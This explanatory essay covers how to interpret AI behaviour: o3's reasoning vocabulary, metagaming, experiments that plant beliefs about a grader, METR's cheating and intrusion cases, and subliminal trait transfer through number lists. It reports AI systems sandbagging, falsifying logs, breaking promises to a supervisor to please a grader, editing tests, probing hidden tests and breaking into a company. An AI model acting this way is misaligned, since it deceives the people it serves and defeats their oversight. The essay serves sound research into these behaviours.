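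The third explanation is that some of o3's words are filler. Writing "disclaim" twice in a row conveys no more than writing it once. The high rate of "overshadow" on science questions, which have nothing to do with oversight, is also evidence against the word having a special meaning related to oversight. But filler could still affect the answer, because every extra token gives the network another round of computation before it produces the answer.

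Different explanations may be right for different words, and counting the words can't show which one is right for each. Replacing them would be a better test. If "watchers" means the people or programs that observe the model, o3 should usually continue in the same way after a researcher replaces the word with that description. If "disclaim" only takes up space, any other word should work just as well. If it is mere residue, deleting it should make no difference. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested Gemma's synonyms by replacement, but the evidence about o3's words comes from reading and counting them.

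Some later OpenAI models show similar habits. Published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contain "illusions" and another o3 favourite, "marinade". OpenAI may have trained these models partly on o3's reasoning, which would support the residue account, but it hasn't confirmed this. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, mixes languages more than its predecessors. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, which fits the dialect account, but that account doesn't explain why they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops. Models from other companies seem to reason in much more ordinary English, so training a model to reason doesn't inevitably produce a vocabulary like o3's.

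### Translating or extending

An interpreter who meets an unfamiliar concept can look for an equivalent in her own terms or, as Winch recommended for Zande magic, extend her terms to make room for it. Looking for equivalents often works even for AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that in a different chess network, probes for ideas such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50% to 65% accurate in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store the familiar ones in a form that those probes can't read.

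Translating "watchers" into plain English as "whoever is observing or scoring the model" also seems enough, but the translator has to start from how o3 uses the word. A reader who gave "scoreboard" its ordinary meaning would misread the sentence, even though it would still make sense. An interpreter can also be too generous. Someone who insisted that every "disclaim" means something would make the mistake that Gellner accused anthropologists of making.

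The chess concepts give the best reason to extend our vocabulary, because Schut and colleagues could describe them only roughly in words and had to teach them by example. We can explain what produced the bishop's move to g5 without these concepts. AlphaZero preferred that line because its search gave the moves in it the highest estimated values, and Schut and colleagues point out that many conceptual explanations may fit the same choice. But the estimates explain only one move in one position, and a player who wants to find the right plan in a new position needs to know what it has in common with the old one.

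## Models that work out what the grader wants

Kalai and colleagues explained DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays partly by noting that tests reward guessing. That explanation holds even if the model has no information about tests. But some newer models write about the systems that score them, and for these models the grading standard may be one of the reasons for an answer, as well as something that shaped their development.

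Someone who says that a model did something "because of the grader" may mean any of three things:

- The grading standard shaped the model: training strengthened the tendencies that scored well.
- The model represents the grading standard: it has information, true or false, about what scores its outputs and what earns a high score.
- The model acts on that information: it would behave differently if it believed that the grader wanted something else.

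*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It circled endlessly, crashing into targets that earned points, and never finished the race. The scoring rule shaped the program, which had no representation of a scorer. A model can also know how it is graded and ignore that knowledge, or act on a mistaken belief about a grader that played no part in its training.

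### Metagaming in o3

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move in it. OpenAI and Apollo Research use the word for a model's "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". A model can metagame without knowing whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use, and it can be wrong about how the mechanism works. Reasoning about scoring and monitoring doesn't count as metagaming if the scenario itself explains all of it.

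One scenario gave o3 an impossible programming task. Its reasoning included speculation about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code, and whether they would detect its way around the requirements.

A narrower kind of metagaming is recognising that a test is checking whether the model behaves well. In alignment tests, the rate at which o3 remarked on this rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, although the training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero in tests of engineering skill. Metagaming in the broad sense rose in both kinds of test, according to a monitor that read the chains of thought.

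Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a scenario called Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to falsify records that exceed a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Researchers also found that o3 didn't become significantly better at telling tests from real use when they asked it afterwards, so it may instead have become more inclined to raise the subject.

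The incentives also affected how often the model remarked on being evaluated. In a scenario about sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), the model found out that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, and such remarks became much more common during training. When OpenAI reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent deployment, there was no such increase.

Later alignment training did not reliably remove metagaming. Between the end of capabilities training and the released o3, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples in the impossible programming task. In the sandbagging scenario it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions (those the developers didn't want) rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. But in Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%.

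Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its programming tool, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The model did not recognise in any of these cases that it was in real use.

### What a mention of the grader leaves open

These figures count what models write. A model that writes about a grader has some representation of one, but the text doesn't show that this representation explains what the model does next.

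In one scenario, o3 answered a survey privately and then had to give a copy to a safety board, which could deny it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. As training went on, o3 wrote more about who might be checking and considered more possibilities for what would earn a reward. The rate of misaligned actions went up and down but ended close to where it started. Reasoning about the grader may have replaced some other cause of the same behaviour, or it may have had no effect, and we can't tell which by counting how often o3 mentions the grader.

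Individual transcripts are often no clearer, because the model considers several theories about the scoring and its final action fits more than one of them. OpenAI concludes that nobody can read the reason for o3's misaligned actions directly from its chain of thought. By contrast, Claude gave a clear but wrong account of how it adds when it said that it carries the 1.

When a model doesn't mention the grader, the omission is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI could not yet tell whether, after alignment training, o3 had stopped falsifying logs for the reasons its developers intended or had learned not to write about the grader.

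Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts from tests designed to encourage this, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

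To show that such a representation affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 by pushing its activations away from grader awareness. This lowered the model's reward in training environments and changed its behaviour, mostly in style and presentation, which is good evidence that the representation affects what the model does. Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

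### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs instead of its activations. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If a model is reward-seeking, two copies with opposite beliefs about the grader should behave differently.

The researchers planted the beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*. They had a language model write thousands of articles, memos, style guides and other documents that took some false claim for granted, then trained the model under study to predict their text. The documents described what somebody rewards or prefers, but never an AI system complying, because the model could then have simply imitated it.

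Planting a belief about the grader alone wasn't enough. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional European law that required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must want compliance with the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learned what the grader prefers might infer that users prefer it too, and follow the preference to help them. The final version therefore set the grader against a rival authority:

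1. Choose a pair of programming styles that are equally correct, such as single and double quotation marks.
2. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards single quotes and, for instance, users prefer double quotes.
3. Train another copy on documents that say the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference, and count how often each uses single quotes.

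If R is the share of answers that use style f, the gap is

R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f).

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers usually converted each rate to log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

The three rivals were users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law, which was a control that should matter little to a programmer. The other two pairs of styles were two ways of building a list and two ways of handling errors. Each authority's side of a conflict had about 4,600 documents, so every copy of the model trained on about 9,200.

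The main subjects were four *checkpoints* of o3, versions saved at successive points in its capabilities training. The researchers trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these copies on 14 sets of programming tasks. Some were routine exercises, while others involved a moral conflict, such as whether to disable a safety monitor, but only the style of the code counted here.

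### What changed over training

On average across the 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of its three rivals grew between the early and late checkpoints. The estimated probability that it had grown was 1.000, to three decimal places, in each case. The gaps in the control pairs, which did not include the grader, changed comparatively little, although the estimated probability of an increase was still 0.98 for users against European law.

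The result also varied with the task. The increase was clear on short programming exercises, but on longer exercises the probability of an increase was only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the rival. On tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced the neutral styles with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed this. In the test, the model could finish a programming task only with a particular tool, and to get access to the tool it had to promise a supervisor never to use it. It broke the promise at these rates:

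| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A version of Log Falsification showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that the late checkpoint already expected graders to reward finished tasks. In the early checkpoint, each set of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest.

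In a transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning included a reminder that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. The reasoning then turned to whether the grader would pass an honest admission that the task was impossible. It concluded that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail, and the checkpoint broke the promise.

This is much better evidence of a reason than a mention of "watchers", because changing the belief changed the action. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, by contrast, models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. But the documents used to change the belief were false, and no real grader had the preferences they described. The two copies therefore acted differently because of a belief about a grading standard, not because of a standard that anybody applied to them.

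An observer can give this explanation without deciding which kind of quotation mark is correct, but must establish that the model holds the belief. Højmark and colleagues checked this by asking each copy who preferred what, and all four checkpoints usually answered correctly.

### Checks on the measurement

To check whether the test could identify whom a model aims to please, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming exercises, the test identified the right one for all three copies. On the other three sets of tasks, it showed the copy trained to please users slightly favouring the grader when the two conflicted.

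Højmark and colleagues blame that copy rather than the method. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training to please users was the least successful of the three. Their explanation is plausible, because the training did move the results towards users. But it also suggests that the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for finding which authority a single model puts first. Differences between the documents, such as how believable they are, could also bias every test towards one authority.

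Another check used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On the choice between ways of building a list, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention the kind of cheating the models had learned, so the models seem to have acquired a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

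The researchers also considered other explanations for the trend in o3:

- Later checkpoints mention the planted information more often. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled it correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But on the ten sets of tasks with moral conflicts, this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers.
- Later checkpoints might reason for longer. The trend remained in comparisons between answers with similar amounts of reasoning.
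- Later checkpoints might find the documents about graders more believable than the rest. When asked to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores for all four authorities.
- The models might have realised that the information was planted. A search of about 80,000 answers found one in which a model considered this, and it was one of the models trained to cheat. The search could detect only doubts that a model had written down.

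In their reasoning, the o3 checkpoints mentioned almost only what the grader wanted, and hardly ever what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted or what European law required. In many cases, a model may have followed the only preference it considered, rather than choosing between authorities. The grader's supposed preference would still be a cause of the code, but the results would be weaker evidence that the model knowingly overrode its developers. The promise-breaking transcript shows that a model can knowingly override them, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

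Stating the opposing preferences in the prompt would have been much simpler. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, both the early and late o3 checkpoints sided with the grader, but the early checkpoint did so more strongly for two of the three possible placements of the information. With GPT-5.5, adding a short label that made the user's message look like a test item turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it.

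They think that models recognise a stated conflict as a test and respond to what they think the tester wants. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint noted that the grader preferred double quotes, wondered whether it was really being tested on obeying OpenAI's leadership, and used single quotes. Judged against the grader described in the prompt, this model was not reward-seeking, but it may have been trying to please the grader it believed was really there.

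This explanation is reasonable, but part of the case for it is that reward-seeking should increase with training and the prompts didn't show an increase. That expectation can't also be evidence that reward-seeking did increase. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would have reduced its gaps. So the claim that the trend is real depends mainly on the planted documents.

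The trend also comes from one training run of one model, before safety training, and mostly from short tasks. The researchers needed many attempts to get the documents to work reliably, so if another model showed no gap, they couldn't be sure whether it was indifferent to graders or the documents had failed. They expect more capable models might notice the planted beliefs and hide their reaction.

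### Ordinary reading or pursuit of a score

Some critics think metagaming is just good reading, because understanding a text includes working out who wrote it and what they want. A student who reads an odd exam question also asks what the examiner wants. On this view, the boundary of "the scenario" exists only in the mind of the person who wrote it, and a model that reasons past it has done nothing wrong. They argue that the observer has set the boundary and then treated the model's failure to respect it as a property of the model.

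The researchers accept that their definition is loose and needs improving, but they think many cases are clear. For example, a model may decide not to cheat on a test of programming skill because a monitor might notice, although the task mentions no monitor. They say metagaming is not harmful in itself. They looked for signs that o3 had taken on a malicious character and found none, and o3 seldom succeeded in cheating during the training they studied. They worry that a model that behaves well because it expects someone to check may not behave well otherwise.

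The critics are right that metagaming is a poor measure of misbehaviour. Their argument is weaker against the causal test, because trying only to work out what the user wants would not lead a model to side with the grader against the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, a user asks the late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A block of data, apparently left in the message by accident, describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

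A critic could still reply that the model had to decide who was really asking. Most of the prompts it saw during reinforcement learning presumably came from training exercises, where the person who sets the task also designs the scoring. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint took an ordinary programming request for a training task and chose its quotation marks accordingly. It might make the same inference about a real request, and so be mistaken about its situation, or it might know the request was real and serve the grader anyway, in which case its goal would differ from the user's. The experiments used only test tasks, so they don't show which would happen.

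Another objection is that training mostly leaves models with habits. Some users complain that a model keeps overstating how well it has done, even after they tell it they dislike this. A model trying to please its judge should have stopped. A habit that once earned high scores would persist, as the boat program's circling did. The researchers answer that the late o3 checkpoint did adapt when its beliefs about the grader changed.

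These two accounts can both be right, about different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may show on some kinds of task but not others. Their method can also separate the two accounts, since a habit should persist when the model's beliefs about the grader change. By that test, the early checkpoint's promise-breaking depended less on its beliefs about the grader than the late checkpoint's did.

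Even for the late checkpoint, the test doesn't reveal the model's ultimate goal. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek approval so that nobody modifies it. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner also fits, because a model that aimed to annoy the grader but always acted against its own goal would produce the same gaps. Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem by defining reward-seeking as sensitivity to a belief, which leaves the model's ultimate goal open.

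### Two cases from METR

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

A run that passes the automatic tests by cheating is a success by the tests' standard but a failure by the standard of the people who set the task. Anyone who wants to know how capable the model is has to say which standard they mean, and finding out more about what caused the model's outputs can't settle that choice.

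Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about a hidden set of tests, and that METR detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. A high rate of cheating does not show why the model cheated, because it could come from habit alone. The model's attempt to find out what the hidden tests contained is better evidence that it represented the tests and acted on that representation, though a routine that had often been rewarded in training could look the same.

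The other case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and concluded in its August report that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

This is a reason-giving explanation, but the reason is unusual. The agents could not have been fully following the scorer's standard, because they were still trying to find out what it was. They needed only to believe that there was a scorer and that understanding it would be useful. An observer who assumed they wanted the answers would have misdescribed what they were doing, much as Winch thought Evans-Pritchard had misdescribed the Azande.

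METR reached its judgement by investigating an incident afterwards, so the judgement has the same weakness as other explanations drawn from what models do and write. Researchers could test this judgement in a sealed simulation by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. If interest in the scorer explains the attack, copies of the agents should be much less likely to leave the test environment when they believe the scorer will fail them for leaving.

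## Training data that looks meaningless to people and still changes a model

The o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour after training on documents that anybody could read and summarise. Models can also change after training on lists of numbers in which people find no message. It would be odd to call the numbers the model's reason for what it did afterwards, so training on such lists is the strongest case for explaining a model's behaviour by causes alone.

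### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a language model a standing instruction to love, say, cats. This copy is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, give an example in which the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
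3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune (train further) another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction.

The student often comes to share the teacher's favourite animal. In one version, from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), the original model named a cat in 8% of its answers about which animal it loves, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher.

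Other traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess task that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. They altered a teacher's activations so that it always tried to cheat, then trained students on number lists it generated. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from one altered at random, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%. The cheating therefore came from something specific to the cheating teacher's lists.

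The trait passes most strongly between copies of the same model. Dubiński and colleagues note that in the original study, a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models. When Cloud and colleagues had language models inspect the lists, the models could not identify the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect, so their order must matter.

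### Why the starting weights matter

A simpler version of the experiment uses a network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides a score for each of the ten digits, it has a few extra outputs that stand for nothing. Training the teacher on the digit scores alone also changes its extra outputs, because both depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. Afterwards it recognises digits far better than chance, though it has never seen a digit or a label.

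Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain this with a formula for an idealised case in which teacher and student each take a single training step:

change in the student's digit scores ≈ η η_T × M Mᵀ × (−g).

Here η and η_T are the sizes of the two steps, and −g is the direction in which the teacher's digit scores had to move to become more accurate. M describes how the shared layers link the digit scores to the extra outputs. The product of M and its transpose, MMᵀ, can't reverse a direction, so the student's scores can't move against the teacher's.

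With one digit score and one extra output, M is a single number that links them. Suppose it is −2, so raising the digit score lowers the extra output. The student copies this fall, and its weights have the same link, so its own digit score rises (−2 × −2 = 4). If the student had started from other weights, with a link of 3, copying the same fall would have lowered its digit score (−2 × 3 = −6).

The formula guarantees only that a single training step does no harm. Real training takes many steps, which break the symmetry, though Li and colleagues argue that part of it survives. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) likewise attributes the effect to the coordinate system that shared starting weights create, rather than to how much information about digits the extra outputs contain.

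### The LoRA critique

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Many researchers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each table of weights W₀ and trains a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A.

B and A are two narrow tables, the rank r is their width, and α controls the size of the addition. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 16,000 at rank 8 and 2,000 at rank 1.

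In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. They varied the rank, the animal, the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). As the rank rose, the effect grew and then shrank. A Qwen student trained on data from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 1.2% of its answers at rank 1, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared.

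The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. In students trained with the usual Qwen prompt, Nief and colleagues recovered most of a preference for cats or eagles by switching on the LoRA addition only where the model processed the word "Qwen".

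Feng and colleagues replied that the rise and fall came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank. Low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

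They think the effect depends on how tightly training constrains the student. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened the effect at high ranks. A student can fit a small set of lists by memorising them, but memorising takes more complex changes as the set grows, and at some point becoming more like the teacher is simpler.

This shows that subliminal learning can occur without LoRA, which answers the claim that it is an artifact of LoRA. But Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning hardly passes on a preference with the amounts of data most studies use. Their finding about system prompts also stands, because Feng and colleagues trained and tested their students with the same default prompt. Feng and colleagues also reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so their figures show how much of a trait can pass, which may be more than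 usually does. It is unknown how far this applies to the OpenAI models in the original study, because OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method.

### An earlier result with images

In 2019, image classifiers had already learned from data that looked wrong to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built their training set as follows:

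1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Change the pixels very slightly, until an ordinary classifier calls the picture a cat. To a person, it still looks like the same dog.
3. Label the picture "cat".
4. Train a new classifier on these pictures, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version they chose the new class at random for each picture. In the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a cat. The classifiers had the following accuracy on ordinary photographs:

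| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row gives the strongest evidence, because a classifier that had learned from the shapes people see would call every dog in the test a cat and score close to zero.

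Ilyas and colleagues conclude that photographs contain faint patterns that go with each class but that people don't notice. The slight changes in step 2 added the patterns that go with cats, so the label "cat" matched those patterns even though the photograph showed a different animal. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes changes that use these patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights.

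Five different network designs learned from the image patterns, although Ilyas and colleagues had altered the pictures using only one of those designs. The patterns also help to classify ordinary photographs correctly, so they are informative even by the observer's standard, once somebody has run the test. By contrast, the trace in the number lists is useful mainly to a near-copy of the teacher and contains no information, correct or incorrect, about cats.

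### Whether the updates explain everything

On one reading of subliminal learning, the student follows no standard, and the gradient updates (the adjustments that reduce its loss) fully explain how it changes. Training made the teacher's numbers more probable, and it also made "cat" more probable because of the way the weights are connected. The effect depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the word "Qwen", which supports this reading because none of these is a reason to prefer cats.

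Hadley and Gultepe looked for a meaningful link between the numbers and the trait. A cat-loving teacher might write more nines, for instance, because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which should have weakened any such link. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model.

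The same process can also make a model more accurate. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while the accuracy of a control student trained on the original model's answers was 26.6%. One kind of cause explains both an arbitrary preference and an improvement in accuracy, as the symmetry principle requires.

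On the other reading, the data carry a pattern that is information for the model, and an explanation has to identify that pattern. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer the best candidate in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal. This shift is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to or remove from the activations. When they removed it while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire the preference from a model that had been given the vector but no instruction.

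The vector also predicts which traits students will acquire. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector never made the original Qwen model name the animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either. Adding a model's own vector generally made the lists its teacher had written easier to predict, whereas vectors from another model, OLMo, made Qwen's lists harder to predict. The lists therefore contain measurable information that depends on the model, which explains why the trait rarely passes between different models.

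Other traits need a more detailed pattern in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on numbers the teacher generated. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training and 20.2% of prompts with new women's names, but to none with men's names. The student therefore learned both the behaviour and the condition for it. It was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

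The steering vector does not fully explain even the animal preferences. Replacing the student's shift along its learned direction with the original model's removed more than half of the preference, but not all. Hadley and Gultepe also found that students imitated a steering vector when their teacher had been altered with one, but not when their teacher had been given an instruction. The results may disagree because Hadley and Gultepe derived their vector from questions about animals, not from the instruction itself.

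The two readings can both be correct about what produced the student. Researchers showed that the vector is a cause by adding and removing it, without deciding whether loving cats is right or reasonable. Information in this sense also isn't an operative standard. Blank and colleagues found that students also learn random vectors, which have no recognisable meaning, so training passes on a direction whether or not it stands for anything.

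But we could not tell from a complete record of the updates what trait the student had acquired. Researchers usually name the trait after the instruction they gave the teacher, and Amjith and colleagues show that this can be a mistake. Students they trained on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a teacher told to love cats. These students seem to have acquired a tendency to mention cats more than an attitude to them. The attitude mattered much more with the colour crimson. Students of a teacher told to love crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher told to hate it.

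An observer needs the concepts of a cat and of liking something to describe these results, and neither concept appears in the numbers or the updates. The observer also has to decide what counts as liking. As with the utilities fitted to models' choices, the student's answers might reflect a preference, a character it is playing or just a greater tendency to produce the word "cat", and its training history is consistent with all three.
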